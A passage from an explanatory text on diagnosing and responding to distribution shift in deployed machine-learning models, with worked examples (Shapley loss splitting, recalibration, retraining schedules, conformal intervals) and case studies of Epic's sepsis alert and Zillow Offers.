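It is best to begin with causes that are quick to confirm and easy to undo:

1. A broken data feed. Look for missing files, old dates, empty fields and records that failed to match.
2. A changed definition or piece of software. Run the same raw records through the old and new versions and compare the results.
3. A changed population. Check whether similar applicants, such as those from the same broker, look the same as before. If they do, only the mix has changed.
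4. A changed relation between inputs and outcomes. Compare the outcomes of new cases with those of similar old ones.

The lender can finish the first two checks within hours, but the fourth has to wait for at least some early repayments. The order also matters because a data fault can look like a change in the population or in the relation. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening falls when people listen less, and more of them will then probably cancel. It also falls when the software fails to match users to their listening records and fills in zeros, but this doesn't make anyone more likely to cancel.

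The researchers simulated both problems and estimated the model's current performance without new outcomes. One method reweighted old users to resemble the new ones, which assumes that the population has changed. The other paired new users with old ones and kept the old outcomes, which assumes that only the records have changed. These were the average errors in the estimated F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cancellations and false alarms:

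| What had changed | Assuming no change in performance | Assuming a changed population | Assuming a data fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users were less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the users' records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the known fault in old records, reweighting those records to match the current population, and scoring the model on them. This generally gave better estimates of the model's performance, but assuming the wrong cause was worse than assuming that nothing had happened. The researchers also introduced the faults themselves and assumed that the team using the model had already identified them.

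Changes in software cause failures of this kind. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives hospitals a checklist of changes in technology, patients and behaviour. Its supplement describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care well until the data management software changed from CareVue to MetaVision, which recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Adjusting the data input solved the problem. The supplement also cites a study of insurance claims from 18 million adults that covered the switch to new diagnosis codes. One in six diagnostic categories immediately became at least 20% more or less common, although people's health presumably hadn't changed so suddenly.

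In a large organisation, the team that notices a change often doesn't own the part that caused it. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking which subsystem introduced the change, then which component, and only then whether outside events could explain it. The company's own decisions can also be the cause. If a sales team starts contacting different customers, a model that ranks offers for them will receive unfamiliar cases even though nothing is broken.

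The procedure can also end without an answer. If it does, the team should record the cause as unknown, because blaming the customers by default may leave a fault in place. If the team does find a cause, it should still check for others, since *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022) conjectures that different sources of shift occur together more often than not.

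### Splitting a loss of accuracy

Once the team has ruled out faults and collected some new outcomes, it can estimate how much of a loss comes from P(X) and how much from P(Y|X). The difficulty is that it can compare the old and new relations only for inputs that occur in both periods. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by defining a shared distribution, S. It gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both the old data, P, and the new data, Q:

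s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

Let R_P(x) be the model's average error on cases with inputs x under the old relation, and R_Q(x) its average error under the new one. The total rise in error is then the sum of three parts:

(average of R_P under S − average of R_P under P)
+ (average of R_Q − R_P under S)
+ (average of R_Q under Q − average of R_Q under S)

A drop in a model's performance can be divided into three parts. The first is large if familiar but difficult cases have become more common, the second if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, and the third if the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in the old data.

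To estimate these parts, the team trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones by their inputs, using equal numbers of each. The team then weights each old case by the classifier's probability that the case is new, and each new case by the probability that it is old, so cases that could easily come from either period count most. The method needs outcomes for some new cases, but far fewer than training a new model would require.

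Cai and colleagues tried this on census data, with models that predict whether someone has a job. They trained one model only on people aged 25 or under, and most of its loss on the general population fell in the third part. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In another test, the training data covered all ages but had too many young people. The first part was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Much of the West Virginia model's loss in Maryland came from the relation, and adding education to its inputs raised its accuracy there from 61% to 70%.

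These conditions were favourable because the researchers had created the shifts and knew which remedies to try. A real team would learn from the split that the relation had changed, but not that education was the missing input.

The same calculation can show why a remedy failed. Cai and colleagues examined a method that trains a network to represent old and new satellite images so similarly that a classifier can't tell them apart. The method reduced the loss from changed inputs, as intended, but the loss from the changed relation grew, and the network did no better on new images than one trained normally.

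### Dividing the loss when causes interact

Suppose a hospital's model is right for 95% of younger patients and 80% of older ones. Younger patients make up 80% of all patients, so overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92%. Then the share of younger patients falls to 50%, and accuracy for older patients falls to 70%. Overall accuracy is now 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 70 = 82.5%, a loss of 9.5 points.

If we change the mix first, accuracy falls to 87.5%, so the mix accounts for 4.5 points of the drop and the relation for the other 5. If we change the relation first, accuracy falls only to 90%, because older patients are still a small group. The relation then accounts for 2 points and the mix for 7.5.

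| Method | Loss from the mix | Loss from the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 4.5 | 5 |
| Relation first | 7.5 | 2 |
| Average of the two orders | 6 | 3.5 |
| Shared distribution | 6.3 | 3.2 |

The two orders differ by 3 points because the older group's share of patients rose by 30 percentage points and accuracy for that group fell by 10 points (0.3 × 10 = 3). Those 3 points exist only because both changes happened, so neither order is more correct. Averaging the two orders splits the 3 points equally between the changes. This is an example of the Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint result that comes from game theory.

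Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, extend this to any number of causes. Let v(C) be the change in performance if only the causes in the set C had changed. The share of cause d is then

the average, over all orders, of v(C and d) − v(C)

where C contains the causes that come before d in that order. The shares always add up to the total change. Ten possible causes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to estimate, so larger problems need approximations.

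In one test, the researchers removed some older patients from intensive care data from the American Midwest to create a known shift, trained a model on the remaining data to predict deaths, and applied it in the South. The Brier score worsened by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data and retraining reduced the gap by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on both regions' data or on only the 250 records available from the South.

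The method depends on four assumptions. The team must know which variables influence which, and it must observe all of them. The causes must be able to change independently, and the new data must not contain kinds of cases absent from the old data. The first assumption is the hardest to avoid. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which X causes Y in one version and Y causes X in the other. The loss is the same in both, but it is due entirely to X in the first version and entirely to Y in the second. The data alone generally can't show which version is right.

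Several later methods relax parts of this. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) combines regression with reweighting, so the result can still be right if some of the fitted models are wrong. The team using it still has to supply the causal diagram. *ShapShift* (2026) explains changes in a model's predictions by applying Shapley values to subgroups defined by a decision tree.

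*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find accuracy losses that an overall average hides, without a detailed diagram. The method first tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost more accuracy than a chosen tolerance. If so, it tests whether a shift in just a few variables could explain the loss. It flags a variable when the data don't rule out that explanation, so with a small dataset it may flag many variables for an expert to examine.

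A cause's share of the loss is also different from the benefit of repairing it. In the hospital example, the relation's Shapley share is only 3.5 points, but restoring 80% accuracy for older patients would gain 5 points because half of the patients are now older. Leest and colleagues call this benefit the repair gain and calculate it for the current population. It is the better figure for deciding what to fix first.

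### Matching the response to the cause

The lender should repair a broken feed or a wrong definition at its source. Until the repair is complete, and for every other cause, it has seven choices:

| Response | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The change is probably brief, and any harm is small or reversible | Harm builds up if the change lasts |
| Restrict use | The errors are concentrated in cases the team can identify | Some people lose the service |
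| Switch to a fallback | The cause is unknown or the repair is slow, and a tested substitute exists | The substitute may be less accurate or lack capacity |
| Correct the output | The ranking is still right but the probabilities are not, as in label shift | It can't restore a ranking that has become wrong |
| Retrain | The population or relation has changed for long enough to provide suitable data | The pattern may change again |
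| Redesign | An input has lost its meaning, an important one is missing or the target is wrong | It is slow and expensive |
| Withdraw | No version is good enough, or another failure could be ruinous | The benefits end, and restarting may be hard |

Finlayson and colleagues match causes to responses in a similar way in their checklist. They suggest recalibrating the model when a disease becomes more or less common, retraining it after a new treatment arrives, and possibly deactivating it temporarily after an unexpected event such as a new disease. A change in the population may need no response if the model is still accurate for every group and the organisation can afford the new mix of groups.

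It also helps to ask what each response would alter. Bennaceur and colleagues distinguish changes to the data, the model, the surrounding system and the requirement, and compared them on the simulated braking system that failed to detect children:

- A larger model scored 17% better on a standard detection test but took 28% longer per image, and the car still braked too late at short distances. The researchers blame the delay. But it was only 1.6 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 cm, so there was probably another reason too.
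- Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children reduced collisions in previously failing scenarios from 100% to zero in normal weather. Further training on 50 examples of failures did almost nothing.
- A new control rule made the car brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85%. Without any retraining, collisions with children fell from 100% to 8%.
- A revised requirement stated the visibility in which the system should work.

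The 8% comes from two collisions in 25 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. Even so, the third result is a good reason to look at the surrounding system before retraining, since a control rule is often quicker to change. The fourth kind of change, narrowing the requirement, needs the most suspicion because a team under pressure may be tempted to redefine a failure as acceptable. A narrower requirement protects people only if something stops the car from driving in thicker fog.

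### Using a fallback

A fallback is worth using if it is better than the product is now, even if it is worse than the product was at its best. Suppose doctors using a simple checklist are right for 85% of both younger and older patients. The checklist was a poor substitute when the model was right 92% of the time, but the model's accuracy is now 82.5%, so switching everyone to the checklist would gain 2.5 percentage points. Switching only the older patients would raise overall accuracy to 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 85 = 90%, because the model is still right for 95% of younger patients. Knowing which group is affected is therefore more useful here than knowing exactly how much each cause contributed to the drop.

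The fallback must also work during the event that broke the product. The lender's older score needs no bureau data, so it would work if the bureau's feed failed, but it would probably fail in a wave of layoffs because it too relies on steady earners keeping their jobs. Human reviewers may be able to account for the layoffs, but two loan officers can't review every application, so the lender has to decide in advance which ones they will review and what happens to the rest.

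While the fallback is in use, the team can keep running the model without showing anyone its output. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this before a model enters a new clinical setting, and it is equally useful before a model returns to service. When the team switches to the fallback, it should set the conditions for bringing the model back. Otherwise it may do so just because the fallback is inconvenient.

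### How long a team can afford to investigate

Finding the cause takes time, and a product that stays in use may do harm meanwhile. With the figures from earlier, the lender's 1,000 loans a month normally earn $152,000. If layoffs have doubled the default rate to 16%, the same loans lose $296,000. Let p be the probability that the layoffs have had this effect. Pausing new loans for a month is better than continuing if

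p × 296,000 > (1 − p) × 152,000

which means that p must exceed 34%. If a pause also costs $50,000 because brokers take their customers elsewhere, p must exceed 45%. The lender can act well before it is sure of the cause. A small lender that couldn't survive several bad months should act at a lower probability than either of these.

This calculation depends on exposure, which is how much new harm the product can do each day, and on the reversibility of both the product's decisions and the response. The lender can resume lending next month, but it can't take back a loan it has already made. A hospital and a property company faced this choice under very different conditions.

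### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, which makes health record software, to alert staff to patients who may be developing it. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts because nurses said there were too many.

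Finlayson and colleagues call these alerts spurious. They blame changes in the patients' characteristics and say that the pandemic altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. This explanation is plausible because COVID-19 also causes fever and because one of the letter's authors chaired the committee that made the decision. But it combines a change in P(X) with a change in P(Y|X), and the letter gives no figures to separate them.

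Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared the period three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the period three weeks after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

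The researchers say that cancelled operations and sicker patients could explain the rise in the share of patients who triggered alerts. Cancelled operations alone could not explain it, because even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen only to 953/6,634, or 14%. The remaining patients must have been sicker, or the model must have been flagging COVID-19 as sepsis, or both. The study didn't measure the model's accuracy, so it doesn't show how many of the extra alerts were false.

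The hospital didn't need to settle this before acting. If each of the 410 extra daily alerts took ten minutes to check, the 24 hospitals were spending about 68 more staff hours a day on them during an emergency. As Wong and colleagues point out, even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short, and procedures designed for bacterial sepsis may not suit COVID-19. Switching off the alerts took effect immediately and could be reversed. Doctors and nurses were still watching the patients, which provided a partial fallback, although they were already under strain.

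The main risk of pausing the alerts was that staff would miss sepsis the alerts would have caught. That risk may have been modest, because the model had weaknesses unrelated to the pandemic. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when it used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, because it relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

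That flaw called for a redesign, because neither waiting for the pandemic to end nor recalibrating the model would have corrected it. Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. Performance still varied widely between institutions and false alarms remained common, so the study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

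### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, started buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. The business, Zillow Offers, needed to predict what each home would sell for several months later. In October 2021 Zillow stopped signing new contracts, and on 2 November it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

In its third-quarter results, Zillow (2021) reduced the value of its homes by $304 million because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. The segment containing Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax that quarter. Zillow later reported that the segment had lost $650 million in 2021 before interest, depreciation and some other costs. The Real Deal (2022) puts the full loss at $880 million.

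Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said that home prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected, and that further growth would make its earnings and balance sheet too volatile. But two weeks earlier, Zillow had attributed its October pause to a backlog of renovations and limited operational capacity, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021).

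The company's own figures support both explanations. The write-down is direct evidence of mistaken prices, which a shortage of builders alone wouldn't produce. But the segment's revenue was $1.2 billion instead of the expected $1.45 billion, and Zillow blamed the shortfall mainly on limits to renovation and resale. The two problems also made each other worse, because the longer a home waited for a builder, the further ahead Zillow had to forecast its price.

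A cooling market is another possible cause. Fortune (2021) reported a slowdown that was especially steep for homes below $250,000. A sudden slowdown after very fast growth could have caused the losses, and would count as a change in the relation between a home's features and its later price. The general level of demand can't have been the problem, because the business lost money in what Fortune (2022) called one of the hottest property markets the country had seen.

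The segment was also losing money before the 2021 pricing errors. Its pre-tax loss was 18% of revenue in the first nine months of 2020 and 20% in the same months of 2021. The causes probably differed, since a young business has to spread its overheads over few sales. But the comparison suggests that more accurate forecasts might have reduced the losses without making the business profitable.

Another possible cause, which Zillow didn't mention in its announcement, is that owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low. Even if a model's errors average zero over all homes, the company will tend to buy homes the model has overvalued. Retraining on more sales would not remove this problem unless the model also accounted for which owners accept offers. We can't tell from the public evidence how much each cause contributed, but mispricing combined with rapid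 growth seems most likely to be the main cause.

The individual errors were moderate. Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each, and The Real Deal puts the average loss at about $25,000 a home before interest, roughly 6% of the price. If 7,000 errors of that size had been independent, they would nearly have cancelled out. But they mostly went in the same direction, so buying more homes increased the total loss.

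Delay was therefore much more expensive than at the hospital. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. That is about 105 purchases a day, so at a loss of $25,000 per home, another month of buying at that rate would have cost roughly $79 million. Even after deciding to stop, Zillow expected to lose $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy, presumably under contracts it had already signed. Its actual losses on homes that quarter were smaller, but the company couldn't have known this in November.

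Pausing or capping purchases would have cost Zillow least before it expanded. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company had to forecast prices six months or more ahead. A company buying 105 homes a day would buy about 19,000 before it could check its first six-month forecasts against resale prices. With a limit of 3,000 unsold homes and an average loss of $25,000 per home, it would lose at most $75 million before it had to stop buying and check what its first homes had sold for.

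## Updating the model

A team that has decided to change the model should usually try the smallest change that could solve the problem. Adjusting one number takes a few hundred recent outcomes, or sometimes none, while refitting the whole model may take thousands. A bigger change also alters more predictions, including some that were right.

### Correcting for a new base rate

Label shift needs the smallest correction. For a case with inputs x, Bayes' rule gives

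P(Y=1|x) / P(Y=0|x) = [P(x|Y=1) / P(x|Y=0)] × [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)]

The left side is the odds of the outcome for this case, and the last factor is the base odds, meaning the odds for the whole population. Under label shift, P(x|Y) stays the same, so only the base odds change:

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

Suppose 10% of patients had a disease when a hospital trained its model, and only 2% have it now. The base odds have fallen from 0.10/0.90 = 0.111 to 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204, so the hospital should multiply every patient's predicted odds by 0.0204/0.111, or 0.184. A score of 0.50 means odds of 1, which become 0.184, and the corrected probability is 0.184/1.184, or about 0.16. If doctors treat everyone whose risk is above 30% and use the uncorrected scores, they will unnecessarily treat all patients with scores between 0.30 and 0.70.

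The hospital can estimate the new base rate without labels, for example by working backwards from the share of patients the model flags, as with the disease test earlier. If the model flags 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of the others, the same rates as that test, then a flagged share of 11.4% means a base rate of 2%.

Another method uses the scores directly. Marco Saerens and colleagues proposed it in 2002, and *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes the steps:

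1. Start with the old base rate.
2. Correct every new patient's score for the current estimate of the base rate.
3. Average the corrected scores to get the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the same model gives flagged patients a score of 47% and the others 2.4%, which were the correct risks at the old base rate. The estimate of the new base rate then falls from 10% to 7.5%, 6.1% and 5.1%, and eventually settles at 2%.

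This method needs well-calibrated scores. The 2019 paper found that temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate neural networks, leaves the average prediction for each class systematically wrong, so it recommends calibration methods that also correct this bias. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes a method with a weaker calibration requirement. It counts the classes among the most confident predictions, then corrects the remaining predictions one at a time, updating the count after each. It was more accurate than the 2002 method on two standard image collections. However, it counts only the most likely class for each case, so it would be useless for a typical credit score. If no applicant's predicted risk of default exceeds 50%, the method will count no defaults.

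All these methods give a wrong answer if P(x|Y) has changed too. A small labelled sample is a good check. Among 200 patients, we would expect 20 to have the disease at the old base rate and 4 at the new one, a big enough difference to notice.

### Recalibrating or refitting

A team with recent outcomes doesn't have to assume label shift. It can recalibrate the model by fitting two numbers, a and b, in

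logit(new probability) = a + b × logit(old probability)

Changing only the intercept, a, multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, as in the base-rate correction (where a = ln 0.184 = −1.69). The slope, b, corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a prediction of 90% becomes 75%. If b is positive, recalibration keeps the ranking of cases the same, so it can't improve the AUC.

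Refitting estimates every coefficient again. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* shows the difference for a model that predicts whether couples will have a baby through IVF. These are three of its coefficients:

| | Original | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
| Sperm injection rather than standard IVF | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
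| Male infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

The new slope multiplied every coefficient by about 0.745, so none of them changed sign. In the refitted model, the effect of male infertility changed sign, but this could be real or noise, since the original and refitted values are both close to zero.

Clinical researchers often use a closed testing procedure to decide how much to change. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* extends it to outcomes with several categories, and *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* applies it to deaths after heart valve operations. It compares the refitted model with simpler ones in turn:

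1. If the refitted model doesn't fit significantly better than the original, keep the original.
2. If it does, but doesn't fit significantly better than the original with a new intercept, change only the intercept.
3. If it beats that too, but not the model with a new intercept and slope, change both.
4. Otherwise, use the refitted model.

The test statistic is twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, which measure how well each model fits the new outcomes. For a model with eight inputs, the 5% limit is 16.9 in the first comparison and 15.5 in the second. If the statistics are 40 and 12, the team should change only the intercept.

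Even this procedure may choose refitting too often. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every form of regular updating was better than none, but that closed testing and automatic refitting never did better than recalibration, and both often needed far more data to do as well. The effects of the inputs may have been fairly stable in that setting. When those effects differ between the old and new data, recalibration may not be enough, according to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*.

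### Reweighting old records

Under covariate shift, the old records still show the right relation between inputs and outcomes, but in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by giving each old record the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

When each old record is weighted by w(x), the weighted average of the model's error on those records equals its expected error on new cases, because w(x) × P_old(x) = P_new(x). *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) describes this weighting as a common approach to covariate shift.

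Suppose the share of the lender's applicants with irregular incomes rises from 20% to 50%. Each old record of an irregular earner gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each record of a steady earner gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Unequal weights make the data less informative. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of this loss, and here it is 640 for 1,000 old records.

If only 1% of the old applicants had irregular incomes, their weight would be 50 and the effective sample size would be about 40, because half the total weight would rest on ten loans. If none had irregular incomes, there would be no records to reweight. Reweighting can't supply information about groups the lender has never lent to, so for them the lender needs new outcomes or a fallback.

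With many inputs, a team usually estimates the weights with a classifier that tells old cases from new. If the team trains the classifier on equal numbers of each, and it gives a record a probability c of being new, the record's weight is c/(1 − c). When c is close to 1, small errors in it change the weight a lot. A record has a weight of 99 if c is 0.99, but 49 if c is 0.98.

Weighting training examples may have little effect on a large neural network, which can fit them all whatever their weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small student-style project on image classification, found that the weights mattered mainly early in training, unless the researchers also penalised large parameters. Its test of covariate shift was inconclusive. Reweighting is also unsuitable when P(Y|X) has changed, as it often does in tabular data.

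### Choosing the training window

When the relation drifts gradually, recent records are more relevant but there are fewer of them. Researchers have studied this trade-off since the early 1990s. If a model trains on the n most recent cases, its error is roughly

√(d/n) + nΔ

Here d measures how complex the model is, and Δ limits how much the distribution changes from one case to the next. The first term is the error from having too few cases, and the second is the error from using old ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ = ½√d × n^(−3/2), so the best window is

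n = (d/4Δ²)^(1/3)

With d = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, that is about 630 cases:

| Cases in the window | Error from too few cases | Error from old cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.010 | 0.326 |
| 630 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 5,000 | 0.045 | 0.500 | 0.545 |

If drift is eight times faster, the best window shrinks to a quarter, about 157 cases, and the total error doubles. These numbers illustrate the trade-off, but a team shouldn't copy them, because the theory leaves out constant factors that differ between models.

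Late outcomes increase the error. If the newest case with a known outcome is D cases old, the second term becomes (n + D)Δ. The best window is still 630, but a delay of 2,000 cases adds 0.2 to the error, which more than doubles it. Getting outcomes sooner would then help more than adjusting the window.

The formula requires Δ, which nobody knows in practice. In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) give an algorithm that doesn't need it. The algorithm compares the latest r cases with the latest 2r. If the two sets differ by no more than chance could explain, it doubles the window and compares again. Otherwise it stops. They prove that its error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee.

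In a simplified version, the lender might find that 8.2% of its latest 500 loans with known outcomes defaulted, 8.0% of the latest 1,000 and 5.5% of the latest 2,000. Chance could easily explain the difference between the first two rates but not the difference between the last two, so the lender would train on the latest 1,000 loans. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) develops this idea for data in categories. Its method compares each window with all the smaller windows it has accepted, instead of only the last one.

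Training only on recent data can be a mistake when changes recur. A shop that trains its model on just the last three months will have no December in its data when it forecasts the next December.

### When retraining repays its cost

Retraining costs money for computing, data cleaning and checks, and a new model may introduce new faults. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) recommends retraining when

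P(shift) > cost of an unnecessary retraining / cost of missing a shift

If retraining costs $20,000 and a shift would cost $100,000 without it, the team should retrain once it thinks a shift is more than 20% likely. This threshold assumes that retraining would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only 60%, the threshold rises to 33%. The team should raise its estimate of the probability of a shift around events such as a price change or a new law.

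Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, consider a whole schedule. Let e be the cost of an error, N the number of predictions per period and α the cost of retraining divided by eN. The total cost is

eN × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period)

If adding one more period's data changes the error rate by at most L, the best schedule over T periods has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings, where α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Suppose a company makes 10,000 predictions a month, each error costs $10 and retraining costs $50,000. Then α is 0.5. If L is 0.01, the limit over eight months is 8 − 7.07 = 0.93, so the company should not retrain during that time.

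The limit is loose, though. It allows four retrainings in twelve months, but even one would cost more than it saved. Retraining in month 6 would lower the error rate by at most 6 points for seven months, saving at most $42,000.

Regol and colleagues also propose a method that forecasts future error rates from a few earlier models and retrains only if that is likely to reduce the total cost. It had the lowest combined cost on six of seven datasets, although its margin was less than half a percent on three of them. On electricity price data, the best possible schedule had five or six retrainings when the retraining cost was low and none when it was high. ADWIN, the drift detector described earlier, triggered about one retraining in each case because its alarms don't depend on cost.

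Other recent studies suggest that many teams could retrain less often:

- *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model through six years of emergency visits. Its average AUC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three.
- *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) looked at models that each forecast many series at once, such as the sales of many products. Retraining them less often reduced computing costs by up to 75% without making them less accurate.
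- In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), regular retraining over nine years gave an average AUC of 0.661. Updating only after signs of drift gave 0.641 at 73% lower cost, with one retraining and two recalibrations.

The last result doesn't clearly favor infrequent updates. The costs are weights that the researchers assigned to each action, and a large lender could lose far more from a 0.02 drop in AUC than it saves by avoiding the retraining.

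### Adjusting prediction intervals as outcomes arrive

Some products need a reliable range more than a precise forecast. Suppose a city predicts 200 ambulance calls for tomorrow, and 90% of its past forecasts were within 30 calls of the true number. It can then give a range of 170 to 230, which will contain the true number 90% of the time if tomorrow resembles the past. This is the simplest form of conformal inference. If conditions change, the range may be too narrow or too wide.

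Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), corrects the range after each outcome:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target share of misses, α(t) is the setting for day t, and err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. The range for day t covers a share 1 − α(t) of past errors. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, and starting from α(t) = 0.1:

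- After a hit, α(t+1) = 0.1 + 0.01 × (0.1 − 0) = 0.101, so the next range covers 89.9% of past errors and is slightly narrower.
- After a miss, α(t+1) = 0.1 + 0.01 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.091, so the next range covers 90.9% and is wider.

Nine hits cancel out one miss, which is why the long-run share of misses approaches 10%. Gibbs and Candès prove that, after T outcomes, it differs from the target by at most

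(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ)

which here is 91/T. After 10,000 outcomes, the share of misses must be between 9.1% and 10.9%. This is true for any kind of shift, even one that an opponent designed. After 1,000 outcomes, however, the guarantee is only that it lies between 0.9% and 19.1%. A larger γ makes the guarantee tighter but the ranges more erratic.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average. Coverage could still be below 90% tomorrow, during a heatwave or in some districts of the city. The ranges also may not be useful, because α(t) can fall below zero, which makes the range infinite. Ranges that included every possible number on nine days and none on the tenth would also average 90% coverage. The method also needs outcomes soon after each prediction. The city learns the number of calls the next day, but the lender would be correcting this month's ranges with loans it made 18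 months ago.

The method works well in practice when outcomes arrive quickly. Gibbs and Candès tested it on the volatility of 12 share prices, including that of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when fixed ranges failed badly. The adaptive ranges kept coverage close to the target for all 12. Fixed ranges can also be too wide. In *Green SARC* (2026), a system for limiting the cost of AI agents, a range based on short conversations covered 98.8% of long ones instead of the intended 90%, so the system would have rejected affordable work. The adaptive method brought coverage back to 90.0%.

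Later methods are designed to shorten the period of poor coverage after a shift. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives limits on the error over short periods without requiring the user to know the size of the shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents a method that also revises past predictions as the model learns. In one simulation, its ranges covered 90.5% of outcomes and were at least a quarter narrower than those of four alternatives, which covered 91.4% to 95.8%.

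### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation changes the model during use, learning only from the new inputs. Simple versions recalculate the averages that a neural network uses to standardise its internal numbers, which can help when, for example, a camera's images become darker. Others, such as TENT, also adjust some parameters to make the network's predictions more confident.

More confident predictions aren't necessarily more accurate. A network can become very confident by giving every image the same label, and without true labels the procedure doesn't penalise this. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes how errors accumulate over long runs until the model predicts only a few classes for all inputs, which researchers call collapse. *Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation* (2024) reports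 that most methods it examined got worse or collapsed over time, and attributes this to the network losing its ability to learn anything new.

The usual remedy for collapse is to restore the original model at regular intervals. Lim and colleagues object that these resets happen whether or not the model is close to collapse, and that they erase useful adaptation. Their method estimates the risk of collapse, resets only part of the network when the risk is high, and tries to recover important knowledge that the reset removed. It did well on long benchmarks, particularly the difficult ones.

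Adaptation doesn't always lead to collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested three methods on 256 batches of images with six kinds of distortion and found no sustained decline. TENT's accuracy on noisy images rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when the noise returned 160 batches later. This is encouraging for short runs, but a factory camera might process 256 batches in a morning, so the test doesn't show what happens over longer use.

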